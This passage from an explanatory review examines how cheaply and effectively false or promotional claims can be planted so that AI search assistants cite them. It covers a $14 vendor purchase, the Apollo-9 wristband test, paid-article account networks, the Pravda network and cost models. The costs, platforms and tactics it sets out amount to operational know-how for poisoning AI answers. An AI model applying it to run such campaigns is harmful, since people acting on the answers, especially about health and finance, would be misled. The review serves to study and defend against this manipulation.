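Another explanation for ChatGPT's perfect record is that it did not search for 75.8% of the queries, many of which were bare keywords for illegal goods. It refused some on safety grounds, but more often it treated the keyword as a statement instead of a question. Neither reason to skip the search would apply to a normal question about which kettle to buy.

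The AI products' rewriting of queries was an effective but unintended defense. When the researchers put the rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% of the searches no longer found the original spam site. Even tiny changes in wording cut the success rate below 10%. The spammers had evidently tuned their pages to one exact phrase. A planted article that answers a question clearly in normal language would depend less on the query's exact wording.

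In a second experiment, Chen, Hong and colleagues built 450 websites to compare seven new techniques aimed at AI search with two baselines. For ethical reasons, they restricted the searches to their own domain, so the sites competed only with one another. The percentages are each technique's share of the successes, and they do not measure how often any technique would beat real pages.

The spam result applies best to attackers who run their own sites. Most of the AI products favored well-ranked domains more than Google did. Chen, Hong and colleagues warn that this could make comments and hacked pages on reputable sites more dangerous. The Fudan team's articles benefited from a similar preference for the platforms that hosted them.

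### Paid promotion against market leaders

Commercial campaigns on such platforms give some idea of how attackers fare against established brands. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, studied a Chinese network of accounts that publishes promotional articles for paying clients. They selected 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight assistants for recommendations in each client's category, such as cat food or exam preparation. For comparison, they chose a leading non-client brand in each category.

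The assistants named the client in 52% of the 334 answers and the leader in 68%. With only 14 questions, the difference was not statistically significant. The client's rate varied widely by category. It was at least 79% in five categories and at most 17% in four others.

Having a strong rival did not explain the split. Assistants named the client 54% of the time where the leader appeared in at least half of the answers, compared with 47% elsewhere. The number of articles a client had published in the past year did not predict the result either. Tang and colleagues could not tell what makes a category receptive.

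These rates show that promoted brands can appear beside established ones, but not that the promotion put them there, because the researchers have no answers from before the campaigns began and some clients also receive genuine coverage. A distinctive claim is easier to trace. Articles from the network ranked bicycle makers as "one king and four queens", with a client as king. When Tang and colleagues asked for a ranking of road bikes, which are widely reviewed, Baidu's Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, and Gemini also repeated it. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

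The network did less well when it had to defend a client against an official record. Tang and colleagues asked the assistants whether two clients, a stock-advice firm and a maker of face masks, were reliable. In 9 of the 50 answers (18%), the assistants cited at least one of the network's articles defending the client. Of the 25 answers about the stock-advice firm, 19 mentioned that a regulator had penalized it.

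An official penalty is unusually strong competition because it is specific, comes from an authority and bears directly on whether the firm is reliable. The result covers only one firm, and the researchers counted any mention of a fine, warning letter or similar measure, regardless of its prominence. Six answers mentioned none, so a customer who asked only once could have missed the penalty.

The assistants' answers were less skeptical when the researchers asked which GEO vendors were good. Of 25 answers, 21 named at least one vendor that advertised through the network, and the most popular of these vendors appeared in 17.

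## What does it cost to get a false claim cited?

The smallest documented payment that got a false claim cited by an AI search engine was $14. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competition, and it is known to have worked on one engine. Vendors advertise much larger effects for up to thousands of dollars a month, but hardly anyone has tested what they deliver. An attacker can also post a claim for free if the sites an engine favors accept posts from strangers.

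### Access to the sites that engines cite

Ordinary users can post on many of the sites that AI search engines cite most. In the March survey by Liu and colleagues, an engine's 20 most-cited sites supplied between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Wenxin) of its citations, and on average 12.7 of the 20 allowed such posts. Baidu's publishing platform Baijiahao alone supplied a fifth of Wenxin's citations, whereas the top site for ChatGPT or DeepSeek supplied only about 3%. An attacker can therefore post on the sites behind much of Wenxin's citations with a few accounts, but would need many more to reach the same share of DeepSeek's.

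How concentrated citations are also depends on the type of question. The top 20 sites supplied a median of 46.8% of citations for product questions but 30.7% for news, so a false news story has to appear on more sites than a false product review to reach the same share of an engine's sources. Targeting several engines takes more work because two engines' top-20 lists shared only about seven sites on average (a Jaccard similarity of 0.2).

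In April the researchers tested 22 publishing platforms connected to frequently cited sites. They tried to open three accounts on each and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. Fifteen of the 22 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. Most required little more than an email address or a phone number. The strictest platforms had requirements that a new user cannot meet quickly. Toutiao, a ByteDance news platform, required a certification open only to accounts with at least 1,000 followers, Reddit required a record of well-received activity, and Yahoo accepted only partner media.

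Daily posting limits slow an attacker down without adding expense. Sohu allowed five posts a day, so one account would need four days to publish 20 articles there.

These counts are by site, not by page. Engines may cite YouTube often because of its established channels, and a stranger's first video might not benefit. The publication experiments partly reduce this doubt, since engines cited articles posted through ordinary accounts on favored platforms but none of the 40 posts on a self-hosted site.

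### The $14 purchase

Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO vendor to do the posting. They invented a research technique, "PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography", and gave it markers such as a resolution of 0.37 micrometers. They checked ten answer engines and three ordinary search engines and found no information about it. They then approached the vendor as researchers who wanted more visibility for a recent publication.

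The vendor offered a self-service package for $70, a managed one for $140 a year, and posting aimed at chosen AI platforms. The researchers took the cheapest option, $14 for posts on Chinese sites. Within 28 minutes of confirming payment, the vendor had rewritten the material and published 13 posts on five platforms: five on Sohu, four on Toutiao, two on the news site Yidianzixun, and one each on Zhihu and CSDN. The researchers opened every post without logging in to make sure it was public.

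At 19:44, an hour after delivery, Doubao cited one of the Sohu articles, and its answer contained the markers.

The price averages $1.08 per post, which seems too low to cover much besides machine rewriting. The vendor could charge so little partly because it already had accounts. They had earlier posts about unrelated industries, and four of the purchased posts went to Toutiao, where a new account could not have published. The $14 paid for brief use of accounts that somebody had already built up, and the expense of building them is part of the cost of running a network.

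This is one purchase from one vendor, with one confirmed citation. Conditions were favorable, both because nothing else on the web mentioned PedoSAT and because Doubao had been among the quickest engines to cite the team's own articles. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100% (the exact 95% confidence interval). If every purchase cost $14 and 2.5% of them worked, an attacker would spend an average of $560 per success. The researchers present the purchase as proof that a payment can lead to a citation, not as an estimate of how often it does.

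### The Apollo-9 wristband

A better-known demonstration aired on China's annual consumer-rights broadcast on March 15, 2026. An industry insider made up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, and got AI models to recommend it. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), he did this at the request of the state broadcaster, CCTV.

China Daily reported that it took hours, and Caixin Global reported that it took days. The broadcaster's own text shows that both are right, because the insider asked two different questions. A Chinese news site carries that text as Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*.

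He had bought a GEO program on an e-commerce site. He entered the wristband's invented features, and the program soon wrote more than ten promotional articles with made-up user feedback and a first-place industry rating. It then published two of them through accounts he had prepared. Two hours later, he asked one AI model about the Apollo-9. The answer, which drew on an article published that morning, praised the wristband's health monitoring, repeated the invented phrases "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level battery life", and recommended it for older users.

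For the harder test, the program published another 11 articles over three days: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". The insider then asked for smart health wristband recommendations without naming a brand. Two models recommended the Apollo-9 and placed it near the top.

The result for the second question matters more, because people do ask which wristband to buy and real products compete for a place in the answer. Within a week, only three of ten engines cited the Fudan team's articles about an invented keyboard, which faced similar competition. But CCTV did not name the models, and its text does not give how often the insider asked or how many models he tried. The number of models matters because two out of two would be a much stronger result than two out of ten.

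Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026), published in a provincial legal newspaper five weeks before the broadcast, describes a similar test. A reporter invented a smart cup whose brand name sounds like the Chinese for "all fake". Several mainstream models recommended the cup within hours and added false shopping prices to its description.

CCTV's text contains no price for the program, so the total cost of the Apollo-9 test is unknown. The program's operator, a Mr. Li, told the broadcaster that publishing sites charge tens of yuan per article. At 50 yuan each, 13 articles would cost 650 yuan, or about $90. The insider avoided that fee by using his own accounts.

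### Advertised prices and demonstrated results

Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 GEO vendors, eight serving the Chinese market and five the English-language market. Eight of the 13 disclosed an entry price. Other sources give prices for particular kinds of result. KrASIA's *GEO or gimmick?* gives a going rate for a mention in DeepSeek's answers, and an executive quoted by Caixin Global described services that shape what investors read about a listed company's earnings.

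| Service | Advertised price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing one article | Tens of yuan (several dollars) | Huanqiu |
| Chinese GEO vendors, entry level | $280 a year to $1,130 a month | Liu and colleagues |
| English-market GEO vendors, entry level | $29 to $2,500 a month | Liu and colleagues |
| A mention in DeepSeek's answers | Several thousand to over 10,000 yuan ($1,400) | KrASIA |
| Shaping answers about a company's earnings | About 50,000 yuan ($7,000) a quarter | Caixin Global |

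These prices are for different services. None of the five English-market vendors advertised posting content across outside platforms. They sold writing help and software that monitors AI answers, so even $2,500 a month would not necessarily get a claim published anywhere. Six of the Chinese vendors did advertise such posting, according to the researchers' table, though they count only three in the text. The survey also missed the cheapest services, since all three packages the researchers were offered in the PedoSAT purchase cost less than the survey's lowest annual price.

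Vendors promise much more than the evidence supports. The services that Caixin Global describes guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about a company's earnings will see the tailored version. Another vendor told CCTV it could get a client into the top three on any platform. Nobody has published a test of either promise. In the Fudan team's ten-topic experiment, where the planted posts had almost no competition, engines cited them in 32.4% of answers.

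Vendors can also meet their own standard of success without changing many answers. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) quotes an industry association official who says vendors ask an AI the same question before and after the campaign. If the brand was absent before and now appears with the expected description, the job is "basically" done. If an engine names the client in only 10% of its answers, a vendor that asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer to show the client. Some clients ask for more, for example that the brand keep appearing when the question is reworded.

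A false claim may be cheaper to publish than a true one. An employee of a GEO vendor told Beijing Youth Daily that the company uses both paid news sites, which AI models weight more heavily, and ordinary accounts on web portals. The accounts cost less and accept material that news sites would reject. But cheap posts may not reach every engine. An official of the China Advertising Association told the newspaper that DeepSeek treats accounts without news credentials as high-risk sources. If it already did in April, that would help explain why DeepSeek cited none of the Fudan team's articles and why a mention in its answers costs far more than $14.

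### Returns to volume

An attacker can spend more by buying more posts. Liu and colleagues tested whether more posts lead to more citations by publishing articles on Sohu about six invented pieces of equipment, including a powered backpack, an exoskeleton motor and a brain implant. They published one article about the backpack, 20 about the implant, and numbers in between about the other four, all using the same template. They then asked all ten engines five questions about each piece of equipment and counted every citation of a planted article.

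| Articles | Citations | Citations per article | Added citations per added article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24.0 | – |
| 2 | 61 | 30.5 | 37.0 |
| 5 | 65 | 13.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 80 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 98 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 128 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

Twenty articles drew 5.3 times as many citations as one, so citations per article fell from 24 to 6.4. In the last column, however, each additional article seems to bring more citations than the one before, after a sharp initial drop. If so, an attacker would have no reason to stop at 20.

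Neither pattern is reliable, because each number of articles was tested on a different topic, published at a different time. If the topic with two articles was unusually easy for the engines to retrieve, that alone would produce the jump from 24 to 61 and the flat stretch after it. The researchers chose this design because adding articles to a single topic would have given the earlier ones more time to be indexed. Randomly assigning several topics to each number of articles and publishing them all on the same day would avoid both problems, but would require many more articles.

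Differences between engines add to the doubt. Grok's citations rose at every step, while Doubao's and Wenxin's peaked at 15 articles. Google AI cited only the topics with the fewest articles, and ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the 53 articles across the six topics.

More citations don't necessarily mean more affected answers, either. Each topic had 50 answers, from five questions put to ten engines. The single article on the backpack can be cited at most once per answer, so its 24 citations came from about 24 answers. The implant's 128 citations could have come from the same number of answers, with about five in each. In that case, extra articles would make a claim look better supported without reaching more readers. They may still be worth paying for, because agents in laboratory tests accepted a claim more often when several different pages appeared to agree on it.

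### Cost per post, per citation and per person misled

A price of $14 can sound alarming or trivial depending on what it is divided by. Three measures are easy to confuse:

cost per post = money spent ÷ posts published

cost per citation = money spent ÷ (questions asked × cite rate)

cost per person misled = money spent ÷ (people who ask × chance that the answer repeats the claim × chance that the reader believes it)

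The cost per post is the only cost with a solid measurement, $1.08 in the PedoSAT purchase, and Mr. Li's figure of tens of yuan suggests that many sites charge several times more. The cost per post does not measure what an attacker gets for the money.

Spending $14 was enough to get at least one citation. A cost per citation calculated from the experiments means little, because it depends on how many times the researchers asked each question. At $1.08 per post, the volume experiment would have cost 4 cents per citation with one article and 17 cents with 20, but asking every question twice would have roughly doubled the citations and halved both figures. A real cost per citation depends on how often the public asks the question, which only the companies that run the engines know.

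Nobody has measured the cost per person misled. Liu and colleagues tracked citations and markers and deliberately did not study persuasion. The cost depends heavily on how many people see the claim and how many believe it, as the kettle example shows. Suppose the $14 package gets the false boiling time into 4.5% of answers to a general question about fast kettles, 1,000 people ask the question while the claim is there, and one reader in five believes it. The attacker then misleads nine people at about $1.56 each. If the claim appears only when someone asks for the Orrin K2 by name, and nobody does, the attacker spends $14 and misleads no one.

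The published tests nearly all resemble the second case, so their low costs do not carry over to popular questions.

### When an attack pays

Whether a price is low also depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, built a game-theoretic model of this decision. Two firms sell interchangeable products and share a market whose value is set at 1 per period. In each period, either firm can pay a cost c to manipulate the AI's ranking, with a probability p of success. A firm that succeeds alone takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value, because users trust the answers less. The expected payoffs are:

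neither firm attacks: 1/2 each

one firm attacks alone: 1/2 + p/2 − c for the attacker

both firms attack: 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c each

Against an honest rival, an attack pays off within one period if its cost, c, is less than p/2. If both rivals attack, their expected gains cancel out, and each still bears the cost and its share of the damage. Mr. Li described much the same dilemma to CCTV, saying that every merchant would like to poison the answers while others refrain.

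Firms that meet repeatedly may hold back for fear of retaliation. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a firm gives to the next period's profit relative to the current one's. If one attack leads both firms to attack forever after, Hu shows that they do better to refrain when

δ ≥ (p − 2c) ÷ (p + (1 − β)p²)

A higher cost lowers this threshold and makes restraint easier, but a lower success rate can raise it. With β = 0.2 and c = 0.005, the threshold is 0.57 if attacks succeed 90% of the time, so firms with δ = 0.8 refrain. If a new defense cuts the success rate to 15%, the threshold rises to 0.83 and both firms attack. The weaker attacks do so little damage when both firms use them that neither has much to fear from a permanent conflict.

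This paradox applies only to attackers with something to lose. The seller of a nonexistent wristband has no market share to protect, and a propagandist may not care whether people trust AI answers. For them, a lower success rate only makes an attack less profitable. The model also assumes each firm can see whether its rival has attacked. Hu acknowledges that real firms see only signals such as rankings and citations, which would make restraint harder to maintain.

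Applying the model to a real market requires expressing the cost, c, as a share of the profit at stake, G. Hu roughly estimates c by dividing computing bills of $15, $50 and $450 from an earlier laboratory study by values of G from $1,000 to $100,000. The results range from 0.00015 to 0.45, which covers both attacks that are almost free and attacks that are profitable only if they succeed more than 90% of the time. The bills leave out the cost of accounts and publishing fees.

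An attack on an honest rival pays when c is below p/2, so the profit at stake has to exceed twice the price divided by p, the chance of success. At the prices above and a 5% chance of success, a $14 package breaks even when the profit at stake is $560, and a service that costs $7,000 a quarter breaks even at $280,000 a quarter. The real break-even points must be higher, because success in the model means capturing every customer, and one favorable AI answer does not do that.

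The success rate, p, is the parameter most in need of better data. Hu takes it from experiments in which the model had already received the manipulated text. In those experiments, some direct manipulations succeeded in up to 100% of trials, but text on an external page succeeded in at most about 25%. Cite rates from live tests can't be used for p, since an answer can cite a page without recommending the product. To estimate p, researchers would need repeated campaigns on a question with real commercial competition, and they would have to count the customers who changed their choice. For c, they would need the full cost, including failed attempts and any fines. Estimating β would require evidence on how many users abandon an engine after bad recommendations, and δ depends on how long each firm expects to stay in business.

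## What does it take to keep many domains or accounts running?

The vendor that published 13 posts for $14 already controlled the accounts it used. To keep a campaign going for months, someone has to maintain such accounts or run their own websites. A website needs yearly domain fees, hosting and a steady supply of text, and a new one lacks the links and history that seem to help a page get cited. An account on someone else's platform needs no domain or hosting and benefits from the platform's standing with search engines, but the platform can close it at any time.

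### A yearly budget for 150 domains

The cost of running a network of websites for a year is roughly

yearly cost = N × (d + h) + A × t + L + r × N × (d + s)

Here N is the number of domains, d the yearly fee to register or renew one, and h the yearly cost of hosting one site. A is the number of articles per year, t the cost of generating one, and L the cost of labor. The last term covers replacing lost sites, where r is the number of replacements per domain per year and s the cost of setting each one up.

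Only the domain fee, d, has a firm current price. Verisign (2026), the company that runs the .com registry, raised its yearly wholesale fee for new registrations and renewals from $10.26 to $10.97 on November 1. Registrars, the companies that sell domains to the public, also pay $0.20 to ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, bringing the total to $11.17 before their markup (*.com Wholesale Price Rises to $11.17 on November 1, 2026*, 2026). The wholesale fee could reach $13.42 by the end of Verisign's current contract, according to Domain Name Wire's *VeriSign announces price increase* (2026).

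A real case suggests a high value for r. For *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions for spreading disinformation. They also found three websites with pages about Armenia copied from Wikipedia. Their owners registered the sites in January 2026, and the hosting company suspended them on June 9. A site that lasts five months needs replacing twice in its first year.

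The example below compares that rate with a loss of one site in ten. All 150 sites share one server at $100 a month, a 2019 price. The other values are made up: one article a day per site at 1 cent each, $30,000 for labor, and $20 of extra work per replacement.

| Yearly cost of 150 domains | 15 replacements | 300 replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and renewal | $1,700 | $1,700 |
| Hosting | $1,200 | $1,200 |
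| Text | $500 | $500 |
| Labor | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Replacement sites | $500 | $9,400 |
| Total | $33,900 | $42,800 |

A twentyfold increase in losses raises the total by only about a quarter. Wholesale fees alone, including those for replacements, come to $1,843 at the low rate and $5,027 at the high rate. Some losses would cost even less, because when a host suspends a site, the owner usually keeps the domain and can move it to another host.

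The hosting arrangement affects the budget much more. Sites that share one server are easy to connect to one another. Spreading them across many hosting companies, at an average of $20 a month each, raises the cost of hosting from $1,200 to $36,000. The extra $34,800 is about 20 times the cost of registering the domains.

The formula also counts a new site as a full replacement for a lost one. An old site may have links and regular crawler visits that a $31 replacement lacks. If engines cited the old site because of these, the operator loses far more than the formula shows.

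### What private blog networks cost in 2019

Both hosting prices come from research on an older business, private blog networks. A private blog network is a set of websites that one operator runs as if they were independent. The operator fills them with posts that link to paying clients, because search engines treat links from other sites as a sign of quality. For *Purchased Fame*, Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2019) bought 12 packages of links for $427 in total. Four cost $6 each and mostly provided links from fake user profiles on existing sites. The other eight all included links from private blog networks and cost between $24 and $86 each.

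A network of 150 sites would have been one of the larger ones that Van Goethem and colleagues found. They started from the sites that carried links they had bought, trained a program to recognize similar sites, and found 3,552. They grouped these by shared clients into 108 clusters, most of them small. Only four had at least 150 sites, and the largest had 540. These sizes are rough, because the sample missed some sites and the grouping may have merged separate networks when clients bought from several sellers.

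The researchers estimated that one seller, SEO Ways, spent about $6,000 a month to run 198 domains on 50 servers. Another, Marketing1on1, had about 1,544 domains, mostly on shared hosting, where several customers' sites use the same server. They estimated its cost at $20 per domain, or $30,880 a month, because it used a variety of hosts and not just those that charged $5. They put monthly revenue at roughly $110,000 for SEO Ways and $172,000 for Marketing1on1. Neither cost estimate includes writing or wages, so profits were probably smaller than revenue minus these costs.

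Clients did not reliably get what they paid for. The most expensive packages raised sites' reputation scores from commercial services, but most of the gains faded within about two months. The test sites did not appear to rise in Google's results after the purchase, and two fell. On Bing, four of the 12 sites rose from outside the top 50 to first place for a query, including one whose package cost $6. The researchers consider 12 packages too few for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that the same spending can have very different effects on Google and Bing.

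They also describe how Google uncovered a large network called Anglo Rank in 2013 and penalized all the sites involved and those of the network's clients. An operator can therefore go for years with few losses and then lose every site at once. This risk is why sellers pay for varied hosting. It also means that an average replacement rate can make a network look safer than it is.

### The Pravda network

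The Pravda network takes a cheaper approach than the link sellers and does little to make its sites look unrelated. According to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), the network published 15,046,455 articles on 88 websites in 47 languages between June 2023 and October 28, 2026. CheckFirst, a Finnish company, has tracked the network since before the EU sanctioned the web company behind it in July 2025.

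Older counts of the sites are higher. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reported 150 domains and 3.6 million articles for 2024, and the American Sunlight Project (2025), a US research group, counted 182 domains and subdomains. The counts treat subdomains differently, so they don't show that the network has shrunk. A subdomain is an address such as us.news-pravda.com, which the owner of news-pravda.com can create without registering another domain.

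*Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), a joint investigation by DFRLab and CheckFirst, reports that the network's operators first registered separate domains for different countries and then, in the fall of 2024, began redirecting them to subdomains of news-pravda.com. By early 2025 they were using 140 subdomains. Registering that many separate .com domains would cost at least $1,564 a year at today's prices, compared with $11.17 for one. The saving is small, and it carries a risk because suspending or blocking the main domain affects all the subdomains.

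CheckFirst found that the sites published around 18,000 new articles a day in the month before its count. That averages about 205 a day per site, or one every seven minutes. Output appears to be level, at about 18,600 articles a day in 2025 (6.8 million in total) and about 17,300 a day in 2026 (5.2 million). CheckFirst's archive more than doubled from 7 million articles, partly because the company recovered older ones it had missed.

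The Pravda sites need almost no writers because they republish posts from Russian state media and Telegram channels, often in translation. DFRLab concluded that the sites appear to be fully automated. It also found that they load articles through an internal interface identical to that of an older group of Russian-language sites, which suggests that the same developers maintain both. The American Sunlight Project, as quoted in Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, thought that one click could translate an article and share it with dozens of sites. The network does repeat stories quickly. In early February 2026, more than twenty of its sites carried the same unsupported story about a call between Ukraine's president and Belgium's prime minister, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

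Investigators have traced the network to TigerWeb, a small web company in Russian-occupied Crimea, but they have not published a budget for it. The sum of about $15 million that DFRLab mentions relates to property valuations by a firm whose website TigerWeb built. TigerWeb's site once shared a Google advertising code with 14 early news sites, so advertising may have covered part of the cost at that time.

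Under the formula, the budget depends mainly on the price of translation and the size of the staff, and outsiders don't know either. If each of the 88 websites had its own .com domain, registration would cost $983 a year. At 18,000 articles a day, the network has to process about 6.6 million a year, which would cost $65,700 at 1 cent each or $6,570 at a tenth of a cent.

A network that produces its own material needs more people. *Projects 2026*, a translation of a leaked Russian plan, sets one Armenian outlet monthly targets of 200 long articles (about ten per working day), 200 news items, 500 illustrations and 10 videos. The plan does not prove that anyone met these targets. The Social Design Agency seems to have saved money on hosting. Baker and Bengani confirmed that 42 websites shown in its leaked screenshots existed, and found almost all of them at one Russian internet address.

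### Mapping 3,755 accounts

Registering 150 domains costs as much as buying about 1,550 posts through a vendor's accounts, at the $1.08 per post that Liu and colleagues paid. Someone still has to keep those accounts working. Tang and colleagues, whose test of 14 promoted brands was described earlier, studied how a network of such accounts operates.

To find accounts they knew were paid, the researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and used the accounts that published them as starting points. One article appeared on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and the other on 360kuai, which belongs to the search company Qihoo 360. They later added Baidu's Baijiahao by searching it for client names they had found on Bilibili.

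From there they worked outward. A language model read the titles of an account's articles and proposed the names of clients. The researchers kept only names that were specific and rare in ordinary writing, searched the platforms for them, and recorded every account with one of the names in a title. They accepted an account into the network if it had published in 2025 or later and showed at least one of three signs of coordination:

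- It promoted at least two clients.
- It used the same title as another account for the same client, or a very similar one.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

The researchers then used the accepted accounts to find more names to search for. By October 23, 2026, they had found 3,755 accounts. They collected the articles of 2,016 of them, set aside 31 genuine news outlets, and analyzed the remaining 1,985.

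| Platform | Accounts found | Accepted | Analyzed | Inferred placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 8,525 | 2,397 | 1,457 | 239,935 |
| Baijiahao | 2,647 | 1,067 | 248 | 186,352 |
| 360kuai | 508 | 291 | 280 | 40,070 |
| Total | 11,680 | 3,755 | 1,985 | 466,357 |

The network may be larger than this. The researchers estimate that they found about 66% of the accounts that such searches could reach on Bilibili, 74% on Baijiahao and 90% on 360kuai. They based these estimates on how often different searches turned up the same accounts.

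### Errors in the map

To check their rule, the researchers had one person label a sample of Bilibili accounts without seeing the signs of coordination. Of the 72 accounts that the annotator could classify, 65 belonged to the network and seven were ordinary. The rule accepted 60 of the 65 network accounts, a recall of 92.3%. It also accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts, so its precision was also 92.3% (60 of the 65 accounts it accepted).

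Nearly all the accounts in the sample belonged to the network, so a rule that labelled every account as part of the network would still have had a precision of 90%. The test shows that the rule finds network accounts well, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that seven ordinary accounts are too few to tell how well it excludes others.

The rule also cannot show that one operator runs all 3,755 accounts. An independent blogger who takes money from two brands would meet the first condition, so the "network" may include the accounts of several vendors and some freelancers.

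The count of 466,357 placements contains errors. Only 11% of these articles name an identified client in the title. The researchers classified the rest by typical wording, the account's history or a trained text classifier. The classifier labelled 159,973 articles as placements, a third of them with a probability below 60%. A human annotator agreed with the final labels on 89% of 153 articles. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.52, where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect.

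Estimates of how many pages cited in AI answers trace back to the network vary widely. Nine assistants cited 1,580 different pages in answer to nine questions about product and service categories. Network accounts had written 4.5% of these pages, a figure that misses copies on other sites. Adding pages with matching titles or bylines raises the share to 7.2%. Adding every page that names the client raises it to 20%, but this includes genuine news coverage. Removing the matches that the researchers found to be wrong or to come from genuine outlets lowers the 4.5% to 3.9% and the 7.2% to 5.8%.

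### Short-lived accounts and long campaigns

The median network account on Bilibili has nine followers, compared with a median of 913 for the 11 genuine news outlets that the researchers found there. On Baijiahao, the median network account has thousands. Even an account with nine followers can be useful to a client, because a search engine may find its articles without help from readers.

Most of the accounts seem to exist only for promotion. Excluding accounts that mainly publish car makers' press releases, 68% of those on Bilibili began with a placement, and 96% published one within 90 days of their first article. Many have names that suggest a news outlet or an expert, and they repost news between placements.

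The operators expanded mainly by adding accounts. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of these Bilibili accounts active each year rose from 349 to 850, while placements per account rose only from 54 to 62. Ranked lists of recommended products grew from 16% of placements to 57%, mainly because new accounts used them. Accounts active in both years hardly changed what they wrote.

Many accounts don't last. Of those that started in 2025, 56% had published no placement in the 60 days before the researchers collected their data. The figure for older accounts was 21%, but it excludes accounts that had stopped before 2025, so it doesn't show that accounts used to last longer. One Bilibili account with three followers published 915 articles for 44 clients after it started in March 2024. It peaked at 93 placements in a month and had slowed to one a month by September 2026. Metaso, a Chinese AI search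 engine, cited it in an answer about private hospitals.

Copying keeps the work per post low. Tang and colleagues found 17,280 cases in which the same title appeared on two platforms. Of these, 7,159 came from 363 pairs of accounts, in which the second account typically posted 32 minutes after the first. The busiest pair shared 737 titles, 99% of them posted within an hour of each other. This speed suggests software or a shared work queue. The researchers matched only titles, so the articles themselves may differ. They also found widely used templates, including a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products that appeared 751 times on 215 accounts.

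Campaigns last longer than many of the accounts that publish them. The researchers counted a client's placements as one campaign until there was a gap of more than 30 days. Among the 111 lesser-known clients with at least 50 placements, the median length of a client's longest campaign was 196 days. A typical client in this group ran five campaigns, and the median time from first placement to last was 862 days. The 196-day figure covers only clients with many placements, and it measures how long accounts kept publishing, not how long AI answers were affected.

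In one large campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements that named the bicycle maker the network called "king". The placements appeared between June 2024 and September 2026, under 716 different titles. A platform that closed ten of the accounts would have removed only about one in twenty of them.

### Whether scale pays

Running more accounts produces more posts, but the clients with the most posts did not appear in more answers. In the test of 14 promoted brands, answers named clients 52% of the time and category leaders 68%. Tang and colleagues compared how often answers named each client with the number of placements it had over the previous 12 months. The correlation was −0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1, and was not statistically significant.

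Fourteen clients are too few to rule out a benefit. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with a correlation from about −0.7 to 0.3. The researchers had also chosen only clients with sustained campaigns, so they were comparing heavy publishers with even heavier ones. In a second test, they asked three assistants about 40 other clients with a wider range of volumes and found a correlation very close to zero. But every client in both tests had some placements, so neither test shows what happens when a brand goes from none to a few, which is where the benefit might be greatest.

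Many of the accounts may contribute nothing directly. Of 453 analyzed accounts on Bilibili and Baijiahao that had promoted the clients in the researchers' first set of questions, the assistants cited 17. Thirteen of these were among the 62 accounts on Baijiahao, and four were among the 391 on Bilibili. No assistant cited 360kuai. Most of the Baijiahao citations came from Wenxin, which belongs to the same company as Baijiahao. For an attacker targeting Wenxin, a few dozen Baijiahao accounts could be more useful than hundreds on Bilibili. The uncited accounts may still help indirectly, because most of the assistants reached the network's articles through copies on other sites.

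These results can't establish what the placements caused, because there are no answers from before the campaigns for comparison. In the first set of questions, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it and in 15% of the others. Planted articles could cause that difference, but so could a brand's real popularity, which would bring both more coverage and more recommendations. The lack of a correlation with volume is also hard to interpret, because a real benefit could be hidden if firms that AI answers ignore respond by buying more posts.

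In a cleaner test, researchers would take a set of similar new products, choose at random which ones to promote and how much, and ask the same questions before and after the promotion. The volume experiment by Liu and colleagues came closer because they controlled the number of articles, though not the topic. They found a rise in citations, which is compatible with the flat result for the Chinese network because the extra citations may be in answers that would have named the product anyway.

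The 52% is not a success rate for false claims either, because Tang and colleagues did not check whether the articles were accurate. Of the placements for lesser-known clients, 96% promoted ordinary goods and services. Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable, so an unlabeled paid article can count as covert advertising even if everything in it is true. Some of the claims do look doubtful. An assistant cited one page, written in a style typical of the network, that ranked a supplement first for a "lung-clearing effect" 87% ahead of its rivals. Health products made up 17% of these placements and financial services 14%, and false recommendations in either field could do serious harm.

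## How long does a planted claim last after it is deleted or exposed?

Deleting a page does not immediately remove its claim from AI answers. In what seems to be the only published test, at least one engine was still citing deleted articles four days later, when the researchers stopped measuring. A claim whose page stays online can last for weeks or months.

Persistence is how long a planted claim keeps appearing in answers. The claim may stop appearing after the author or hosting platform deletes the page, a search engine demotes or blocks it, or someone exposes the deception. One of these can happen without the others.

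The page, the claim and the operation behind them can also last for different lengths of time. A page lasts as long as its text is online or in an index. A claim lasts as long as answers present it as true, whichever page they rely on, and an operation lasts as long as the people behind it keep publishing. An engine may cite a page that is still online but call it a hoax, or repeat a claim after its original page is gone.

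### Four days after deletion

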